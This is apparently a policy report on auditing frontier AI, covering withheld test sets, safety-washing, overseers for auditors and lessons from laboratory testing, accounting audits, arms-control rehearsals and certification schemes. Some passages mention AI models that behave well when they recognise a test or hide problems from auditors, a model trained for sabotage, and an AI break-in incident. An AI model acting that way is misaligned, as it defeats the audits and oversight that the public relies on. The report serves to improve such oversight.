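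Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing their method but keeping some of the test cases private. Suppose an auditor writes 400 scenarios and publishes 200, chosen at random so that the two halves start out about equally difficult. If a model a year later handles 95% of the public scenarios safely but only 80% of the private ones, it has probably learned the public ones, and 80% is the better guide to its behaviour. The true figure for unfamiliar situations may be lower still, because a developer can train on thousands of generated imitations of the public scenarios. For this reason, ISED argues that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

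Private tests are hard to keep private, because an auditor who sends them through a developer's ordinary service leaves a copy on the developer's computers. *Position* (2025) argues that audits must protect both the developer's model and the auditor's tests, and finds that current methods protect the tests particularly poorly. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without permission. They also suggest adding distinctive markers to the material so auditors can later check whether a model was trained on it. Apollo Research advises using private tests only rarely, because each use gives developers another chance to select for models that pass.

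Secrecy also keeps readers from judging whether a private test is any good. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run private tests across many companies' models, with no dominant funder and no company representatives on their boards. These organisations could compare models without publishing the questions, though someone would still have to inspect them on the public's behalf.

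Practice with ready-made attacks therefore isn't enough for a team in training. A team that can run only public tests is limited to the ones developers have had the most opportunity to prepare for.

### When a shallow audit becomes advertising

Safety-washing means using an audit to make a product look safer than the evidence justifies. Apollo Research listed it as one way auditing could do more harm than good. It also worried that developers might do less safety work themselves because they expected auditors to catch any problems, and might use a clean audit as a legal defense after an accident.

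Building up auditing gradually increases the risk that outsiders will trust an audit too much. The first audits are the shallowest, and beginners may do much of the work, but people who read "independently audited" in a press release can't tell whether the audit took three weeks or three years. Starting anyway has benefits, since even weak audits catch some flaws and give auditors experience. But a shallow audit can still do net harm if its clean result persuades people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

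Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level, its scope, what it excluded and why, and any reservations. But a level such as AAL-1 will mean little to most readers, and it doesn't indicate how skilled the auditors were. A plain account of what the audit could have missed would help readers more.

For example, in an AAL-1 report on Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers, the auditors could state that they tried for three weeks to get past the classifiers and found no method that worked across the blocked categories. They would add that they had not checked who could use the model without the classifiers, and that they could not have detected deliberate concealment by the company. They could then give their record on practice targets, such as 16 of 20 planted flaws found and one false alarm on 20 sound models, and state that their conclusion lapses if Anthropic changes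 the classifiers. All of this fits in one paragraph, which an insurer could use to set a price.

The expiry condition matters most for tests of a model's behaviour. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings from these tests go out of date faster than findings about a company's security systems or governance, because jailbreaks and models change quickly.

A company could still quote only the sentence about finding no method that worked. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor should attest that any audit summary the company publishes is fair. The contract could also give the auditor the right to publicly correct misleading advertisements.

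### Who audits the auditors

Many of these safeguards need somebody to enforce them, and the organisations involved disagree about who that should be. Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may assess a company or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews, and argues the assurance profession already has decades of experience setting such standards.

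Brundage and colleagues want a new overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise financial auditors. The new body would be a nonprofit, so it could pay staff more than a government agency, but government would give final approval to its standards. It could inspect audits, impose fines and withdraw credentials. Several governments would appoint board members, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the seats, so that it would be harder for one government or industry to control the body. Since legislation takes time, they suggest that independent watchdogs begin by publishing assessments of auditors at least quarterly.

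Evaluators have started to write their own rules. METR, Meridian Labs and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. OpenAI, one of the companies under assessment, has also published recommendations for third-party evaluations that it hopes will inform standards.

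Most of these groups would gain from rules that suit them. Desai's firm, Schellman, could win business if the accord's auditors needed formal accreditation. Staff of Apollo Research, METR, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper recommends more auditing and that governments buying from frontier AI companies require them to have explicit insurance for AI risks. It states that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. These interests are a reason for legislators to be especially careful with any proposal that would make its author's own product compulsory, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

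An overseer that repeats audits may be harder to staff than to design. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. The overseer would need to hire some of the same people, leaving fewer to carry out the audits.

An overseer could partly avoid this problem by testing teams on models with planted flaws. It would need skilled engineers to build the models, but it wouldn't need to be better than the teams at finding flaws, because it would already know what the flaws were. It could use the same models to test many teams. These tests would measure only how well teams investigate models. To find out whether an auditor had asked a company the right questions or had accepted a weak answer, the overseer would still need an experienced person to go through the records.

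## What other fields learned from phasing in audits and rehearsing inspections

An overseer that tested AI auditors on models with planted flaws would be adapting a method from medicine called external quality assessment. An organiser sends the same samples to many medical laboratories and scores their results against the right answers. The rounds repeat for years, so the scores are fairly direct evidence of whether laboratories improve with repeated testing and feedback. Company auditing, arms control and product certification have also phased in or rehearsed difficult checks, but have measured the effect on skill less well.

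### Laboratories that keep taking the same kind of test

Most published schemes report improvement. In *Evaluation of a worldwide EQA scheme for complex clonality analysis*, which covers a scheme for diagnosing lymphoma, laboratories that had taken part once averaged 90.0% on one of the genetic tests, and those taking part for the fifth time averaged 98.6%. But the first group had 15 laboratories and the second had 29, so the first average can't include every fifth-time laboratory's first attempt. Laboratories may have learned, or the weaker ones may have left before the fifth round, as weaker players do in red-teaming competitions.

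Following the same laboratories over time helps only partly. *The Italian External Quality Assessment Program for Cystic Fibrosis Sweat Chloride Test* found significant improvement among eleven laboratories that kept taking part, but they chose to stay, and laboratories that gained nothing from the feedback had less reason to do so.

Changing membership can also hide improvement. *RAS screening in colorectal cancer* describes a British scheme for laboratories that test KRAS and NRAS, two genes that affect the treatment of bowel cancer. The share of laboratories making mistakes on KRAS had been below 10% since 2009, but it rose to 16.7% in 2014–15, when the number of participants grew from 64 to 84. Most of the laboratories making mistakes were new. The share later fell to 6.5%.

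A laboratory that fails once will often pass the next time without having learned anything, because its failure was partly bad luck. *The Italian external quality assessment for RAS testing in colorectal carcinoma* describes a similar scheme in which 56 of 88 laboratories passed the first round. The other 32 received new samples about three months later, and 23 of them passed. If all 88 had been equally good, each would have had about a 64% chance of passing any round, so about 20 of the 32 would have passed the second by luck alone. If the laboratories differed in skill, those that failed were probably weaker than average, and fewer would have passed by luck. The 23 passes are therefore slightly more than luck would predict, although the second set of samples may have been easier.

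The size of an improvement can also depend on which round is used as the baseline. *Implementation of GeneXpert MTB/Rif proficiency testing program* reports that the share of laboratories in Uganda with unsatisfactory scores on a tuberculosis test fell from 12.5% in the first full round to 3.7% in the fourth. In the pilot before the first round, the share was only 6%.

In a newer Thai scheme for a tuberculosis urine test, five of 30 laboratories failed the first round and one of 40 failed the last. *Toward a National Tuberculosis Lateral-Flow Urine Lipoarabinomannan (LF-LAM) External Quality Assessment Program* reports the change as statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). A two-sided version of the same statistical test on those counts gives about 0.08, so the evidence of improvement is suggestive at best.

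Some schemes show little or no improvement. Between 2011 and 2015, Brazil's public laboratories went through ten rounds of testing on their counts of CD4 cells, which doctors use to monitor HIV. *External quality assessment for CD4 + T-lymphocyte count test* reports failure rates between 7% and 15%, with no clear trend. The average was 11.4% over the first five rounds and 10.7% over the last five.

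How laboratories use their scores may explain some of the difference. When laboratories that measure malaria drugs in blood got poor results, they looked for the cause and received technical advice from the organisers of their scheme. *Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing Program* reports that these laboratories' overall error scores fell by 41% between the first and last rounds. The Italian sweat-test organisers held two meetings a year to discuss results. Brazilian laboratories may also have had help, so the comparison doesn't prove that advice makes the difference. It does fit the conditions for learning from experience, since people can see from a score that they went wrong but not why.

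Laboratories also get practice from their ordinary work. *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality* found that laboratories made about 28% fewer KRAS mistakes for each step up in the number of samples they tested per year, for example from under 10 to between 10 and 99. Busy laboratories may also have better equipment or staff. If they are also more likely to stay in a scheme, long-standing participants will score better whether or not taking part improved their work.

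### When the laboratory knows it is a test

A laboratory that recognises a test sample can give it to its best technician or run it twice. Its score then reflects its best work, which may be much better than its work on a patient's sample on a busy afternoon. AI auditors have the same problem with target models that behave well when they recognise a test, and an overseer would have the same problem with auditors who know they are being tested.

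Uganda's programme for tuberculosis microscopy avoids this. It rechecks slides from each laboratory's routine work instead of sending out samples, and the second reader doesn't know the first reader's result. The laboratory doesn't know which slides the programme will recheck, so it can't give them special treatment. *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* followed 660 laboratories that stayed enrolled for all ten years, so dropout can't explain the trend within that group either.

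| Type of error | 2008 | 2017 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 2.9% | 0.7% | 76% |
| False positives | 12.8% | 8.6% | 33% |

This is the best evidence among these studies that testers improve when someone regularly checks their work. But it has no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from new microscopes, better training or a stronger national tuberculosis programme rather than rechecking.

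A European laboratory network mixed old cases in with new ones to tell whether results had improved because the laboratories were better or because the samples were easier. *Analysis of measurable residual disease by IG/TR gene rearrangements* reports that laboratories did far better on one difficult case the second time. Some staff may have remembered it, which would be a bigger problem with models that have planted flaws. An overseer could give the same model to new teams each year and compare their results with those of the previous year's new teams, but that would measure changes in training across the field, not what any one team had learned.

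### Cheaper audits after Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of US listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. It also requires attestation, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls. Larger companies had to comply first, from late 2004. Regulators repeatedly postponed attestation for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted many of them from it.

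*Fixing 404* (Grundfest, 2006) quotes a former chairman of the audit overseer as admitting that "the first round of internal control audits cost too much". Costs then fell, though people disagreed about how far. According to *Big four releases SOX 404 report*, a study commissioned by the four largest accounting firms put the fall at 44% for larger companies in 2005, to $4.8 million, and projected a 31% fall for smaller ones, to $860,000. The larger companies must therefore have spent about $8.6 million in the first year. The firms that paid for the study were selling the audits, so they had an obvious interest in showing that the high costs were temporary.

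Accountancy Age's *Audit costs drop in US* (2006) reports that audit fees fell by 7.4% overall in 2005, but by only 0.6% at companies with revenue above $5 billion. The two sets of figures cover different companies, and audit fees pay for the whole audit, so they don't contradict each other. But they suggest that much of the saving came from inside the companies. A company has to document all its controls for the first time only once, so the second year is cheaper even if neither the company nor its auditor has become more skilled.

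The change in the auditing standard can't have caused the 2005 drop because it came two years later. In 2007 the overseer adopted Auditing Standard No. 5, which encouraged auditors to focus on the greatest risks, and the SEC, the US securities regulator, issued guidance for managers. The SEC's 2009 study examined whether these reforms had made compliance more cost-effective. By then most larger companies had also had several years of practice, so a simple comparison of costs before and after 2007 would mix the effects of the new rules with those of experience.

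Companies that first came under the rule after 2007 could help separate the effect of learning from the effect of the changed standard. Such a company has no experience of attestation, but its auditor may have plenty. If experienced auditors did these first-year audits much more cheaply than auditors new to the work, under the same standard and at similar companies, that would be evidence of learning. Lower first-year costs than in 2004 would not be enough, because the new standard could also explain them.

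Even a clean estimate of cost savings would be weak evidence of competence, because an audit gets cheaper both when auditors work more efficiently and when they check less. Audit deficiencies, cases where an inspector finds that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, are a better measure. Inspectors were still finding them in these audits years after the expensive first round. But the deficiency rate is hard to compare over time because inspectors deliberately look at riskier audits and may become stricter, so a rise might reflect better inspection rather than worse auditing. To track auditors' skill, an overseer would have to inspect a random sample every year by the same rules.

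GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, found that Section 404 compliance costs more at larger companies but is a heavier burden on smaller ones. The same would be true of frontier AI audits. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, and a company with $20 million in revenue 5%.

Exempting small companies makes some sense in accounting, where a small company's collapse mostly hurts its own investors and creditors. It makes less sense in AI, because a small developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can do as much harm as a large one. Phasing in audits according to a model's capabilities, and helping small developers pay for them, would avoid leaving such models unaudited.

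### Rehearsing inspections before a treaty needs them

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, so the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for it, has never carried out a binding on-site inspection. It has instead rehearsed inspections in a large exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and a larger one in Jordan in 2014.

*Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes the second exercise, in which inspectors spent five weeks beside the Dead Sea with 150 tons of equipment, investigating whether a fictitious country had tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty allows up to 40 inspectors to search an area of 1,000 square kilometres. More than 250 experts from about 50 countries took part in the exercise in various roles (Sweeney and Tuckwell, 2016).

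The CTBTO prepared for this in stages over four years. It ran build-up exercises in Austria and Hungary to practise particular methods, and field tests in Jordan, according to CTBTO's *High-level group observes IFE14's field activities* (2014). Some of the practice ground turned out to be too easy. One team, which uses seismic sensors to find the small aftershocks that follow an underground explosion, had tested and improved every part of its system during the build-up exercises. CTBTO (2015) reports that steep changes in terrain in the mountains of Jordan limited the team's work considerably, in ways its earlier experience had not led it to expect.

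This supports rehearsing, but it also shows that a sequence of easier exercises can miss problems. The team had fixed the problems it encountered, but this one did not arise on flatter ground. An audit team that practises on cooperative chatbots could likewise face problems it has not rehearsed when it first works with a company's internal systems.

CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* reports a preliminary assessment by John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, that the 2014 exercise had clearly improved on the one in 2008 and on the three build-up exercises. Walker was well placed to judge, but the two large exercises took place in different countries six years apart, and better planning, new equipment and more money could each explain some of the improvement. The 2014 exercise alone cost an estimated $10.3 million, according to Kimball (2014)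 in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, which would pay for at least 17 AAL-1 audits. At that price nobody can run enough full rehearsals to estimate a detection rate, so the CTBTO's exercises are mainly useful for finding procedures that fail.

Britain and Norway rehearsed a kind of inspection closer to AI auditing, in which inspectors must verify the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. The two countries studied managed access, in which the host controls what inspectors can see and where they can go. They also studied information barriers, which are devices that process a sensitive measurement and show the inspector only a limited result. AI auditors need similar arrangements to check a model without learning a company's secrets.

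The participants began with what they considered the "easiest" task, verifying the dismantling of one warhead out of many (Hoibraten, 2011). The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* describes two stages. In December 2008 the host and inspecting teams negotiated what the inspection would cover and visited the facilities. In June 2009 the inspectors returned to monitor the dismantling of a single, notional warhead. The United States and Britain held their own familiarisation events at the Burghfield and Pantex weapons sites, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's (2017) list of their joint exercises.

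A preliminary visit of this kind would suit frontier audits. Much of METR's early work with Anthropic went into finding out what to ask for and whether the company could provide it. An auditor could settle both questions in an unpublished dry run and use the real engagement to find problems.

The British and Norwegian researchers also widened their questions over time. UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported on two main areas, the information barrier and the managed access exercises. UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) listed a third, "confidence in verification processes". An inspection can follow every agreed procedure and still leave the inspectors unsure whether to believe the result. A separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 ran into this problem, and Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* notes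 how easily the participants' confidence was disrupted.

None of these exercises can show how well inspectors would catch a determined cheat. The hosts were playing a part for a few days or weeks and had nothing to lose if caught, whereas a government hiding a real warhead would have had years to prepare. The same limit applies to practice audits of an AI model that a colleague has trained to commit sabotage.

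### Deadlines and the supply of assessors

In 2017 the European Union adopted stricter rules for medical devices. Most devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess manufacturers, and every notified body had to get approval again under the new rules. There were 18 approved bodies in 2020 and 42 in 2023, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) reports 53 by early 2026, including those approved under a companion regulation for diagnostic tests. The EU postponed the start of the rules by a year, to 2021, and later extended the deadline for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028.

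Approving a notified body doesn't immediately give it much capacity. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, collected figures from 41 of them at the end of 2025. Together they had issued 17,260 certificates, but 33 had issued fewer than 300 each, and the median was 68.

The number of certificates is growing, but so is the number of applications. The February 2025 figures come from *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. The October figures come from Chen's *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis* (2026), which cites the European Commission's survey.

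| Medical devices, excluding diagnostic tests | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications so far | 28,489 | 33,175 |
| Certificates so far | 12,177 | 17,549 |
| Difference | 16,312 | 15,626 |

Notified bodies issued about 5,400 certificates in eight months, or 670 a month. At that rate, they could clear the difference between applications and certificates in roughly two years if no more applications arrived. But manufacturers submitted about 4,700 new applications over the same eight months, so the difference shrank by fewer than 700. This difference somewhat overstates the queue, because some applications are refused or withdrawn.

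More assessors would fix only part of this. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025) reports that assessing a manufacturer's quality system and product together takes 13 to 18 months at 60% of notified bodies, and longer at many of the others. On average, 58% of that time is spent waiting for the manufacturer. If a notified body did its own share of an 18-month assessment twice as fast, the whole process would still take about 14 months. The most common reasons for refusal were that the application was incomplete (39%) and that the device fell outside what the notified body was approved to assess (26%), so there can be enough assessors overall but too few for some types of device.

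The US Defense Department tried to phase in outside cybersecurity checks of its contractors but stopped before the main phase began. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the three levels of the department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves. Those with sensitive defence information need an accredited outside organisation to check 110 requirements every three years, and government assessors handle the most critical cases. The programme was to take effect over 36 months from 10 November 2025. It began mostly with self-assessment, and outside assessment was due to follow a year later.

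CMMC has a training ladder much like the one that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors. People first qualify as professionals, who can work on an assessment while a certified assessor makes the final decisions. They can then become assessors themselves. To lead a team, they need at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. This is a sensible way to train people, but anyone who starts without assessment or audit experience will need at least three years to qualify as a team leader, even if the deadline is sooner.

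By December 2025 the programme had 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead assessments, in 92 authorised organisations. GAO found that the department had not worked out and documented what it would do if there were too few assessors. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the outside assessments. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), gives compliance costs and bureaucracy as the reasons and doesn't mention a lack of assessors. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the mismatch between the numbers of companies and approved assessors contributed to the suspension.

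Summit 7's *Are there really too few CMMC assessors* (2026), from a firm that sells compliance services, disputes that there was a shortage and argues that contractors weren't ready. Assessors awarded 207 certificates in July, but Summit 7 estimates that they could have handled 433, assuming that only half the possible teams were working and that each completed two assessments a month. *CMMC Bottleneck*, from another vendor, ISI Defense, reports 125 certificates in February against a capacity of 1,496. The two vendors must have made very different assumptions, because the number of assessors did not fall by two thirds between February and July.

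Both found spare capacity, and Summit 7 is probably right that few contractors were queuing for an assessor in July, though most did not yet need a certificate. Summit 7 cites the department's estimate that demand would peak at 16,610 certificates a year, nearly seven times July's rate, and calculates that meeting that demand would take about 3,500 certified assessors. It expected the workforce to reach that size by the end of 2027 if growth continued. The suspension makes that less likely, because people have little reason to train for a requirement that may never return. Summit 7 had already heard that some firms were laying off assessors.

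The department is still deciding what to do. In September it was reviewing more than 1,100 industry responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Its chief information officer wanted the programme to rely less on point-in-time assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October.

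The White House accord on frontier AI covers far fewer companies, so it won't produce a queue of thousands. Both mistakes could still recur, because auditors are scarce and nobody has checked whether the companies' records and controls are ready for an audit. To tell which problem they have, regulators could track how long ready companies wait for an auditor and how long auditors wait for companies once an audit has started.

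### How close these cases are to frontier AI

The cases differ from frontier AI in three ways that affect how much auditors can learn from practice.

| Case | How fast the target changes | Whether anyone knows the right answer | Whether the subject hides things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory schemes | Slowly | Yes, for test samples | No |
| Section 404 audits | Slowly | Rarely, though some errors surface later | Sometimes |
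| Inspection exercises | Slowly, though physical evidence fades | Yes, the organisers | Only as part of the exercise, apart from real secrets |
| Device and cybersecurity certification | Rules last for years, products change faster | Rarely | Applicants may overstate their compliance |
| Frontier AI audits | Within months | Only for planted flaws | The company might, and so might the model |

The best evidence that practice works comes from laboratories, but testing tumour samples differs from auditing frontier AI. An AI model may hide problems during a test, which a tumour sample can't do, and the signs auditors look for may change within a year, while a mutation looks the same.

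Even there, a modest change in the task can raise error rates after years of good results. The British scheme for bowel cancer began with the gene KRAS and later added NRAS. All 19 laboratories that reported an NRAS result in a pilot got it right. But the share of laboratories making a mistake on at least one of the two genes, which had been under 10% for years, reached 33.3% in the first round of 2015–16, before falling to 10.2% in the next. New participants account for some of the rise, as they did for KRAS. AI auditors face a new target with every major model release, so a team's record from last year may be a less reliable guide to its performance until it has practised on the new generation.

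Planted flaws can't show what auditors miss in real work. For that, Uganda's method may be more useful than a better exam. Auditors now read very large numbers of transcripts, or have AI models read them, and pass nearly all as harmless. An overseer could give a random sample of the passed transcripts to a second reader who doesn't know the first verdict.

Transcripts are one of the few things in frontier auditing that are as plentiful as laboratory samples. The overseer would need to recheck about 570 transcripts from each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed problems as large as Uganda's, from 2.9% to 0.7%. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts. The second reader would have to be more reliable than the first, perhaps a senior auditor with more time per transcript, or two people who must agree. Rechecking works only on transcripts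 that somebody has collected, so it would not have found the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6.
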